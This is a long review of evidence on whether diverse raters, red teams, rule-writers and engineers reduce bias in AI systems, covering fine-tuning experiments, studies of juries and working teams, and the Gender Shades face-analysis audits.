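A good test would randomly assign people to mixed or uniform teams after matching them for red-teaming experience and familiarity with AI. All teams would have the same model, time, pay and instructions, and would choose their own targets. The uniform teams should be drawn from several groups, one group per team, because if they were all white men, researchers couldn't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of replacing white men.

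The researchers would then merge duplicate reports and have a separate panel check the rest without knowing which team submitted them. The panel should include members of the affected groups, record its disagreements and count false alarms. The main result would be the number of distinct, confirmed harms each team found, counted separately for each subgroup because a team could have the highest total and still miss every harm to disabled people.

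A third set of teams could be uniform but work from a guide written by people from the affected groups. If these teams did as well as the mixed ones, developers could get much of the benefit by paying for a good guide, and fewer people from those groups would have to read abuse about themselves. If the mixed teams still did better, the more likely explanation would be that their members can notice something unexpected during a conversation.

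Such a trial would need many teams, which may be why nobody has run one. Suppose teams of five find an average of 20 distinct harms, with a standard deviation of 6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three harms, researchers would need about 63 teams of each kind. That is 630 people for the basic comparison, while STAR had 225 red teamers.

In a cheaper study, people would work alone, and researchers would then combine their reports into thousands of simulated teams, much as Rastogi and colleagues did with small panels of raters. This would show whether people from different groups find different harms, if enough people from each group took part. It could not show whether team members help one another when they talk, or whether the most confident member persuades the others not to report what they saw.

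## Fine-tuning studies: does the choice of raters change the model?

Changing who rates a model's answers can change what the model writes, but the measured effects are small. Developers' decisions about how to combine the ratings and train on them have had larger effects.

### A test with American and German raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, fine-tuned copies of seven models on different groups' ratings and compared the copies' answers. They took prompts about gender from existing red-teaming and bias datasets and had a chatbot with no safety filtering answer them. They told the chatbot to answer some prompts as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone who wanted to promote equality, so the answers varied widely. This produced 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, which they also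 translated into German.

The 1,095 raters lived in the United States or Germany. They were the people left after the researchers excluded about a quarter of recruits for failing attention checks, rushing or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. Each rater scored five answers on toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings). That makes 27,375 ratings in total but only 5,475 for each quality, so each answer got about three ratings per quality. People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time.

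Some of this disagreement was between groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating and 21% lower odds of seeing more stereotyping. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of finding an answer more emotionally aware, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than white raters. Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings. Ali and colleagues describe these differences in odds as if they were percentages of the ratings themselves, which makes them sound larger than they are. If women called 40% of answers toxic, men with 18% lower odds would call about 35% toxic.

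Members of each group also disagreed among themselves. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### Training on one group's ratings

The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a higher-rated answer more probable relative to a lower-rated one and does not use a separate scoring model. For each comparison, they trained one copy of a model on one group's ratings and another copy on an equal number of ratings from a contrasting group.

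OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the copies' answers, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as present or absent. The table combines results from all seven models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

| Whose ratings | Quality scored | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
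| White instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini labeled about five more answers in every 100 as emotionally aware. Each effect was limited to the quality that the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional awareness.

In all three comparisons, the model trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly scored better. Women had seen more toxicity than men, while liberals and white raters had seen less emotional awareness than conservatives and Black raters. This is probably because strict raters mark down more answers, which gives the training method more examples of what to avoid.

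If these results hold, they don't favour a diverse pool of raters. A developer who wanted only to reduce toxicity would do best to hire only women as raters. Ali and colleagues compared single groups with each other, not a mixed pool with a uniform one of the same size. If the effects of ratings simply add up, a pool of half women and half men would produce toxicity about midway between that of an all-female pool and an all-male one. The argument for mixing them would then have to be fairness to both groups.

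Another problem is that the judge was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings may be biased. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with theirs 85% of the time. But Occhipinti's team found that other language models' ratings came closest to those of white and college-educated people. If GPT-4o-mini's ratings do too, it would tend to give higher scores to a model trained on white raters' idea of emotional awareness. Black users might prefer the other model, and the researchers could have tested this by asking Black and white raters to compare the two.

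All seven models were also "uncensored" versions, which refuse far less than ordinary chatbots do, so their toxicity could fall a lot. A commercial chatbot that seldom insults anyone has less room to improve, so the choice of raters could affect its average toxicity less.

### What happens to disagreement in training

Suppose the five people who judged a joke about Dalits in the earlier example now choose between answer A, which contains the joke, and answer B, which doesn't. Four prefer A and the fifth, who is Dalit, prefers B. Let m be the amount by which fine-tuning raises the log-probability of A minus the amount by which it raises that of B. If a share q of the ratings favour A, the average loss that DPO tries to minimise, in the form Ali and colleagues give, is

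−q·log σ(m) − (1 − q)·log σ(−m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is lowest when σ(m) = q, which means m = ln(q/(1 − q)). If the developer keeps all five ratings, q is 0.8 and e^m is 4, so the loss is lowest when A is four times as probable relative to B as it was before training. If the developer uses a majority vote instead, q becomes 1. No finite value of m then minimises the loss, and the model moves further towards A for as long as training continues. Keeping the fifth rating therefore limits the model's shift towards the joke but does not reverse it.

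Ali and colleagues tested five aggregation rules on the toxicity ratings. The table compares the resulting models with the same models before fine-tuning. The figure of 260 is an estimate based on the share of answers that raters disagreed on.

| Rule | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
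| One person's rating per answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | about 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but keeping every rating also supplied three times as many labels. Requiring unanimous ratings may have done poorly mostly because it discarded 85% of the answers. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because each produces one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, with a third of the labels. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to fully explain the results.

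Majority voting was at a disadvantage here, though, because with about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. If three people gave 1, 3 and 5, the average would be 3, but the "majority" rating could be any of the three. This may be why majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating. A developer with 20 raters per answer and a yes-or-no question would have fewer ties, so the disadvantage of voting might be smaller.

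The experiment also measured only average toxicity, so it can't show whether the raters a majority vote would have overruled were happier with the model trained on their ratings.

Other technical choices mattered too. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when the researchers used the five-point ratings, but by only 0.198 when they converted the ratings to yes or no and dropped the neutral ones. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while another method, group relative policy optimisation, reduced it by 0.020. That difference is four times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Training on emotional awareness ratings alone still reduced toxicity by about 0.15, so a large part of the improvement did not depend on toxicity ratings.

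### Whether a model serves the people who rated for it

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) found no clear tendency for models trained on a group's own ratings to predict that group's views best. They showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that were similar except for the group they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. The crowdworkers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and leave the other, then guessed what the average American would say. The researchers had chosen 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters were especially divided.

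Politics, age and education affected people's own answers. Political independents had 19% lower odds than Democrats of accepting unequal treatment of the two comments. People whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds than those with a bachelor's degree. Gender and race made no significant difference.

Lerner and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each group, using the group's guesses about the average American as labels. They didn't use personal opinions because the older dataset they added to get enough examples contained few of them. They repeated the training with 20 random splits of the data. The table shows how accurately the classifiers predicted each group's answers, where chance is 50%.

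| Group whose answers were predicted | Trained on the same group | Trained on the contrasting group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White raters | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-white raters | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

Classifiers trained on a group's own labels were clearly better at predicting that group's answers for white raters and people under 38. For non-white raters and people 38 and over, training on the contrasting group's labels worked better. The differences for women and men were within the margin of error, and a classifier trained on Democrats' labels predicted Republicans' answers about as well as one trained on Republicans' labels.

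The classifiers' results differed significantly by raters' gender, race and age. Lerner and colleagues report no such difference for politics, although raters' politics had affected the ratings. They suggest that some groups' answers may be easier to predict because those groups supplied more labels or agreed more. Unequal amounts of data could also explain some of the differences between classifiers. The 20 splits reused the same labels, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the differences.

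The team also combined the group classifiers by giving each one vote, so that small groups of raters counted as much as large ones. This was more accurate than a single classifier trained on everyone's labels for eight of nine broad groups. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-white raters and from 63.0% to 68.4% for white raters, which widened the gap between them from 6.5 to 7.9 points. Combining classifiers often improves accuracy regardless of who labelled the data, so a stricter test would compare this result with that of an equal number of combined classifiers trained on random sets of raters.

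### When more raters from a group don't seem to help

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about recruiting raters. They report that the judgments of four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, were least similar to those of the largest group of raters in their study, young men from sub-Saharan Africa. They infer that adding raters from a group is not enough to bring models closer to its judgments, and suspect that the cause is pretraining, the word-prediction stage before fine-tuning.

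The models labelled online posts for qualities such as offensiveness and hate speech. The researchers identified "ghost predictions", labels that no human had given to the same post, and calculated how unusual each one was. They summarised each model with three numbers describing the spread of these scores. They summarised each rater similarly, using the mismatch between the model's predictions and that rater's labels, and then measured how similar the two summaries were.

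Only one of their four datasets had a suitable balance of demographic groups. For ten groups in that dataset, they calculated the share of members who were among the quarter of raters most similar to a model. If group membership made no difference, the share would be about 25% in every group. When they based the models' summaries on the other three datasets, the share was about 22% for young sub-Saharan African men and 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

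This design can't show whether recruiting more raters helps, because the researchers compared the 169 young men with finished models and didn't train the models on the men's labels. It also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because all four models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions and the mismatch could have arisen at that stage. Comparing each model with its version from before fine-tuning would help separate the two causes. Fine-tuning on sub-Saharan African raters' labels would test more directly whether those raters can make a difference.

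The mismatch itself is also uncertain. The difference between 22% and 25% is five or six people out of 169, and the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. When the researchers based the models' summaries on the same dataset as the raters', the group's share ranged from 13% for one model to 27% for another. Lai and colleagues argue that the near-identical results from the other three datasets point to a cause common to all the models. Alternatively, three numbers may be too crude a summary to tell the models apart.

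Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can move a model towards a population's opinions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to match the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions. On questions left out of the training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is an exact match. Some of that gain may have required no knowledge of public opinion, because adjusting how strongly the original model favoured its top answers, without retraining, reduced the distance to 0.17.

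A model can match the opinions of a whole population and still be far off for groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is off by 60 points for each, but its overall figure of 50% is correct. Jo's result is therefore a reason to doubt that pretraining permanently sets a model's opinions, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would help a badly represented group.

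### Rules written by the public

People can also influence fine-tuning by writing rules instead of rating answers. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model revises its own answers to fit written principles, called a constitution. A model also uses the principles to choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and these choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to supply the principles.

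The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and location. They could not match by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. Participants proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant, offensive or incomprehensible, leaving 275 statements.

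Software then divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other group that agreed. A statement with 90% support in both groups would score 0.81. One with 98% support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.69, below the effective cut-off of 0.723, even though 84% of participants would support it if the groups were equal in size.

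This rule protects a large bloc of dissenters but not a minority scattered across both groups. A statement could have passed even if every disabled participant had opposed it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the process offers no formal guarantees and ignores established results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences.

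Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and the other from Anthropic. They tested both on BBQ, a set of questions that measure whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer. The model with the public's constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, including age, race and religion. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. The public's constitution included a preference for answers that were accessible and adaptable to disabled people, while Anthropic's did not focus specifically on accessibility.

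The two models did equally well on general knowledge and mathematics. Raters found the model with Anthropic's rules slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. (One table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but in the text a higher score is better.) The model with the public's rules matched Americans' political opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the ideological range. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

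The experiment is good evidence that changing the rules changed the model, although there was only one training run for each constitution. It is much weaker evidence that diversity mattered, because the researchers did not collect a third set of rules from an equally large but uniform group. A single employee with a disability might have suggested the accessibility rule. The baseline is also out of date, because Anthropic has since adopted a different constitution for its current models (*Living constitutions*, 2026).

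In a newer experiment, models trained on two sets of rules drawn from people's input had almost the same bias scores. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, on ten rules each. For one copy, a language model inferred the rules from raters' choices between pairs of answers. For the other, half the rules came from raters' written reasons for their choices, and half from survey participants' statements about how AI should behave in general.

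| Measure | Rules inferred from choices | Rules from reasons and general statements |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias, information missing | 0.0614 | 0.0626 |
| BBQ bias, information given | 0.0236 | 0.0257 |
| Discriminatory answers to 100 red-team prompts | 6% | 0% |
| Harmful or violent suggestions, same prompts | 37% | 11% |

A developer who looked only at BBQ, where 0 means no bias, would conclude that the choice of rules made no difference. In BBQ a model picks from a few fixed options, while the red-team prompts let it write freely, which may give prejudice more chances to appear. But the difference in discriminatory answers rests on only six answers, which the researchers classified themselves.

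Bell and colleagues also found that raters explaining their choices between ordinary answers used words related to fairness in 0.7% of cases, compared with 11.5% of survey participants describing how AI should behave. The two groups were made up of different people, but the different questions they answered probably explain more of the gap. A Dalit rater comparing two cake recipes, for example, has no reason to mention insults about caste.

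## Experiments on programmers and on working groups

Besides collecting ratings, developers choose a model's inputs, write the code that trains it and decide when it is good enough. In a field experiment with about 400 engineers, skewed training data caused most of the bias in their programs, and women's programs showed no sign of being less biased than men's. There is more support for mixed teams in research on working groups, but the average benefit is small, and sharing information can lead a group to treat equally good candidates unequally.

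### Four versions of one assignment

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked every engineer to write a program that predicted people's maths test scores from the kind of details found on a job application. Each engineer then applied their program to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. Together the programs made about 8.2 million predictions, which the researchers could check because the people had taken the test as part of an international OECD skills survey.

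About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task counted as graded homework. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience, though 31% had been software engineers at a household-name company. The rest were US-based freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years of experience. Most participants were therefore early in their careers, and a company's senior engineers might behave differently.

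The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, but mainly from less variance |
| Skewed | The reminder and a guide to correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone |

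The experiment's public registration, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes the skewed sample as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. Suppose women average 260 points, but the sample leaves out many high-scoring women, so the women in it average only 240. A program trained on this sample will tend to predict women's scores about 20 points too low, and doubling the number of records chosen in the same way would not correct the error.

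The researchers scored every program on a representative population, so engineers with the skewed sample stood to gain by correcting it. They also randomised the rewards. Some students had to reach a higher accuracy than others to pass, and some earned more extra credit for the same improvement. According to the registration, the freelancers could earn prizes and bonuses for accurate predictions.

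Cowgill and colleagues checked for bias by comparing the predictions with people's true scores and by giving the programs pairs of candidates who were identical except for sex. A program that gives the woman in such a pair a lower score is using sex itself. But the paired test can miss bias that works through other details. A program that doesn't use a candidate's sex will pass, yet it may still underestimate many women if it has learned from the skewed sample to predict low maths scores for people in mostly female occupations.

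### Better data and harder work

Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. The researchers assigned the samples at random, so differences between the engineers are an unlikely explanation. The four-page conference summary does not include the amount of bias the representative sample removed, but it attributes a third of the benefit to the engineers' effort and the rest directly to the data. Engineers with representative data spent longer on their programs and responded more strongly to the randomised rewards.

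The researchers argue that people put in more hours when the data are good because each hour of work achieves more. The training experiments described earlier leave out this effect, since researchers changed the data and kept the training procedure the same. Those experiments may therefore understate what better data would achieve in a company. By the same reasoning, a bonus for accuracy will probably produce less improvement from engineers stuck with a skewed sample.

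In *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, an account of a talk by Cowgill, Klein (2020) reports that the data explained more of the bias than the programmers did, but that programmers contributed too, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. The experiment was better at measuring the effect of programmers' effort than the effect of any prejudice they held.

The reminder cost almost nothing and made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance. Individual programs differed less from the typical one, which remained about as biased as it was without the reminder. Perhaps the reminder prompted engineers to check their work but didn't show them how to correct the sample.

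The guide explained in plain language the established methods of correcting for a skewed sample, such as giving extra weight to the kinds of people it under-represents. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but they may have been more able or more conscientious than the others, so their success doesn't show what would happen if everyone followed it. Most did not follow it, and the programs from the group given the guide were worse than those from engineers who had received only the reminder.

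Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in the registration that programmers might misunderstand new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly. A company that responds to a skewed dataset by circulating a technical memo could easily run into the same problem. Replacing the dataset is more expensive, but it works even if programmers ignore the memo.

### Women and minority engineers

Women made up 29% of the engineers. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women's programs were less biased than men's, or that minority engineers' programs were less biased than those of other engineers. They also did not find less bias in the work of engineers who scored low on an implicit association test, which here measured how readily people associate careers with men rather than women.

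This counts against a simple version of the argument from experience. Women had an obvious reason to question data that made women look bad at maths, and the students among them would have earned better grades by correcting it. But they couldn't know from their experience of sexism that a particular spreadsheet was missing its high-scoring women. As with the 3-point performance gap mentioned earlier, belonging to the affected group helps little when people can't see the fault in the material they receive.

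The comparison between engineers is also much weaker than the one between datasets. The researchers could randomise the data but not the engineers' sex or ethnicity, so differences in training or experience could have hidden an effect of either. The comparison could also have missed a modest difference. With roughly 116 women and 284 men, the margin of error on the average difference between women and men is at least 0.22 standard deviations.

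The evidence on ethnicity is even weaker. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, while 52% were East Asian, 28% white and 15% Indian. That 5% is around 20 people, or about five in each of the four groups, and the margin of error when comparing them with everybody else is about 0.45 standard deviations. The training sample was also skewed against women, so Black and Latino men had no particular experience of that bias. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether Black engineers are better at spotting bias against Black people.

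VentureBeat covered the study in an article whose web address still contains the claim that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias. The site has since corrected the headline and text, noting that the original versions misinterpreted the findings. Cowgill and colleagues reported no such ranking. The corrected article states that, individually, everyone was more or less equally biased. This slightly overstates the result, because a study can miss a real difference, especially when one of the groups has 20 people.

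### Averaging men's and women's predictions

The finding that does favour mixed teams is that averaging predictions from a man and a woman improved accuracy more than averaging predictions from two men. Men's and women's programs were about equally good, but two men's programs tended to make similar errors, while a woman's errors were not correlated with a man's. If the errors in a mixed pair really are uncorrelated, averaging halves their variance, by the formula for correlated errors given earlier. The summary does not give the correlation between men's errors, which is needed to calculate how much worse an all-male pair would do.

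For these teams, the researchers took finished programs and calculated what would happen if a manager averaged their outputs. The engineers did not work together, so none had to persuade a colleague or risked being talked out of a good idea.

The improvement in accuracy does not mean less bias, because averaging predictions leaves a shared bias in place. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women's programs were less biased, so a developer who wants fairer predictions for women has more reason to buy representative data than to pair up the engineers.

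It is unclear whether the gain comes from mixing the sexes or just from using fewer men. The summary reports correlated errors for pairs of men but gives no separate result for pairs of women. If two women's errors were also uncorrelated, an all-female pair would do as well as a mixed one.

The reason for the correlation is also uncertain. Male students may have taken the same earlier courses, preferred the same algorithms or discussed the homework, although the researchers adapted the design to deal with possible cheating. If the choice of algorithm is the cause, a manager could get the same benefit by averaging two different kinds of model, whoever wrote them. Comparing mixed pairs with pairs of men who had used different methods would help to settle this.

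In the registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua named accuracy as the main outcome and planned to compare men with other programmers. The registration's public text does not mention correlated errors or averaging, so the result about them needs replication more than the result about data does. Cowgill's CV from May (2026) lists the study as a 2020 conference paper, with no journal version.

The result applies better to scoring transcripts than to red teaming, where the developer usually combines lists of faults instead of averaging scores. The experiment did not test whether men and women overlook different faults.

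### Testers who differ from the customers

Early users of a new product do something closer to red teaming. In *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments*, Cao, Koning and Nanda studied an online platform where early users try start-ups' newly launched digital products. On a typical day, nine in ten users were men. Products aimed at women that launched on such days grew 45% less over the following year than products aimed more at men.

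Products for women might have grown more slowly for other reasons, such as a shortage of investment. Cao and colleagues therefore used changes in the mix of testers that were unrelated to the products. They conclude that a mismatch between testers and intended customers has a lasting effect on a product's success.

This is some of the better evidence that the choice of testers matters after a product launches, a period that studies of raters and red teamers seldom cover. But growth is a commercial outcome. Male testers may have overlooked faults that women would have reported, or they may have had no use for the product and not recommended it to anyone. Only the first explanation would support hiring a more varied red team.

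### Mixed juries

In 2006 the psychologist Samuel Sommers published an experiment on groups that, unlike the engineers and early users, had to reach a decision together. Mock juries of six watched a video of a Black man's trial for sexual assault. Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two Black members.

| Average per jury | All-white | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 38 minutes | 51 minutes |
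| Facts of the case mentioned | 26 | 30 |
| Factual errors | 7.3 | 4.1 |

The mixed juries mentioned slightly fewer facts per minute, so the extra time could explain why they mentioned more facts overall. But it can't explain why they made more than 40% fewer errors, since they had more time to make them.

Part of the improvement came from white jurors, who mentioned more facts and made fewer errors in mixed juries than in all-white ones. Before anyone had spoken, about a third of the white members of mixed juries thought the defendant guilty, compared with about half of those in all-white juries. The make-up of the jury, and perhaps the prospect of having to justify a view to Black colleagues, probably affected how white jurors thought about the case, since the Black members had not yet had a chance to share any special knowledge.

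Sommers decided the make-up of the juries, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the effects of mixing people than Cowgill's comparison of men and women. It is most relevant to panels that meet to discuss a model's outputs. Panel members might check a chatbot's claims about Black defendants more carefully if some of their colleagues were Black. This effect is unlikely among crowdworkers who label outputs alone and never learn who else is rating them.

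The experiment involved only about 30 juries and a single case in which race was prominent, so it is unclear whether a mixed panel would be more careful about errors unrelated to race, such as one in a weather forecast. The jurors also watched the same evidence, whereas red teamers have to find their own. Without all-Black juries for comparison, the results can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of having Black members.

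### Ordinary working teams

Across many kinds of team, the benefit of diversity is much smaller than the jury results might suggest. A 2024 meta-analysis by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined more than 2,600 results from 615 reports. Teams performed slightly better on average when they were more diverse in demographics, in job-related traits such as education, or in ways of thinking, but all three average correlations were below 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, diversity accounts for 1% of the variation in performance, and a team with above-average diversity has about a 53% chance of performing above average.

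Much of this research compares existing teams, so even a small correlation may not reflect a benefit of diversity. Successful companies might find it easier to recruit from many groups. The performance measures also differ from what an AI developer would want to know. Sales results, for example, don't show whether a team is better at recognising insults.

Wallrich and colleagues found somewhat more positive correlations for complex tasks and for tasks that called for creativity, so the prospects are better for red teaming, in which people have to invent attacks, than for routine labelling. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents the task as the overlooked explanation for decades of conflicting evidence on whether teams do better than people working alone. Although that question differs from whether diverse teams do better than uniform ones, the importance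 of the task is another reason to test AI review directly instead of relying on an average across sales teams, juries and laboratories.

A direct test would need nearly 800 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, a correlation of 0.1. The red-team trial outlined earlier had 126, which gives the same chance only if the correlation is at least about 0.24.

### When sharing results narrows a group's choices

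Members of a working group usually share their findings, and this can produce unequal treatment even when nobody starts out prejudiced. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, tested this with a hiring game. In each round, ten managers each hire from one of ten groups of candidates and learn whether the hire succeeded. In one version, managers see only their own results. In the other, they also see all their colleagues' choices and results.

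The researchers ran the game with simulated managers that updated their estimates by the rules of probability, with copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and with 2,000 people, who earned bonuses for successful hires. Only the colour of an icon distinguished the groups of candidates, so the players had no existing stereotypes to draw on.

When one group really was the best, sharing helped the simulated managers identify it about 170 rounds sooner and led all three kinds of manager to make more successful hires. When the groups were equally good, sharing didn't improve results, but it did concentrate the hiring.

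Gao and Bai measure concentration by entropy, H = −Σ p_k·log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share of hires from group k. The last two columns of the table convert the average entropies to 2^H, which is easier to interpret. This is the number of equally used groups that would have the same entropy. It is 10 if the managers hire evenly from all ten groups and 1 if they hire from only one.

| Managers | Rounds | Gain from sharing when one group is best | Groups in use, working alone | Groups in use, sharing results |
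|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 | 2.1% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.8% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

When people shared results about equally good groups, one group received more than half of the final round's hires in over 78% of games. The GPT-4o managers gave about 80% of their hires to one group. Gao and Bai describe the models as more prone to concentrating hires in this way than the simulated managers, but the games differed in length, so the results are not strictly comparable.

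The cause is an early run of luck. Suppose every group succeeds half the time, but the first few hires from the green group all happen to do well. Managers working alone have different luck, so one comes to prefer green and another blue, and their choices roughly even out. Managers who share results all see that green is ahead, so each sensibly hires from it, and together they stop collecting the evidence that would show the other groups are just as good.

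The danger resembles the one in Fazelpour and Steel's simulations, where misleading results spread through a team whose members trusted one another completely. Gao and Bai found that making their simulated managers more willing to experiment, or more optimistic about groups they had not tried, reduced the concentration but did not remove it. An expanded version of the research, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, reports the same pattern among hiring professionals.

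Gao and Bai did not vary the managers' backgrounds, so their study is not evidence for or against diverse teams. The managers also exchanged results without discussing them, and discussion might have led someone to ask why nobody was hiring from the blue group. The finding is more useful for deciding how a review team should share information, whoever is on it.

Red teamers who can all see a running list of successful attacks may keep pursuing the first kind that worked. This helps if that fault is much more serious than the others. But if dozens of faults matter about equally, the team could find many examples of one and none of the rest, and a varied team could lose the benefit of its members' different starting points. Having people test alone before they compare notes would reduce this risk. So would paying only for new kinds of fault, unlike in the hiring game, where a tenth success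 with the green group was worth as much as the first.

Developers who use several copies of a language model to judge outputs have a similar reason to collect the verdicts separately. If ten copies can read one another's verdicts and the first few happen to agree, the rest may agree because of them. The agreement of all ten would then be little better evidence than the first few verdicts.

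## Deployed systems before and after audits and data changes

Three companies sharply reduced their face analysis software's errors on darker-skinned women after an outside audit in 2018. This is some of the best evidence that a deployed system can become less biased, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new data. No comparable before-and-after record appears to exist for a system whose review team changed.

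### The Gender Shades test

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, sold software that labelled faces in photographs as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested all three products in *Gender Shades*. They found that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one existing US government benchmark, so they built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament.

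A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The sample was roughly balanced, with 21% darker-skinned women, 25% darker-skinned men, 23% lighter-skinned women and 30% lighter-skinned men. The table shows how often each company's software chose the wrong sex.

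| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The choice of test set affected how bad the software looked. If IBM's software had kept the same error rate for each of the four groups on the government benchmark, its overall error rate there would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%. A company that looked only at that average could easily have missed the problem.

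The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked separately at the 437 South Africans, 91 of whom had lighter skin. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and poses. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans, so differences between countries' photographs can't fully explain the gap.

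Skin colour may not fully explain it either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rarer in the training data. Research on face recognition, a related task, gives some reason to take this seriously. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes two experiments with photographs of African American men, in which the pairs of different men that software was most likely to confuse had about the same range of skin tones as ordinary pairs. If hairstyle, for example, were part of the cause in Gender Shades, a developer could add many darker-skinned women to the training data and still gain little unless their hairstyles varied too.

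### The same test a year later

The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
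|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
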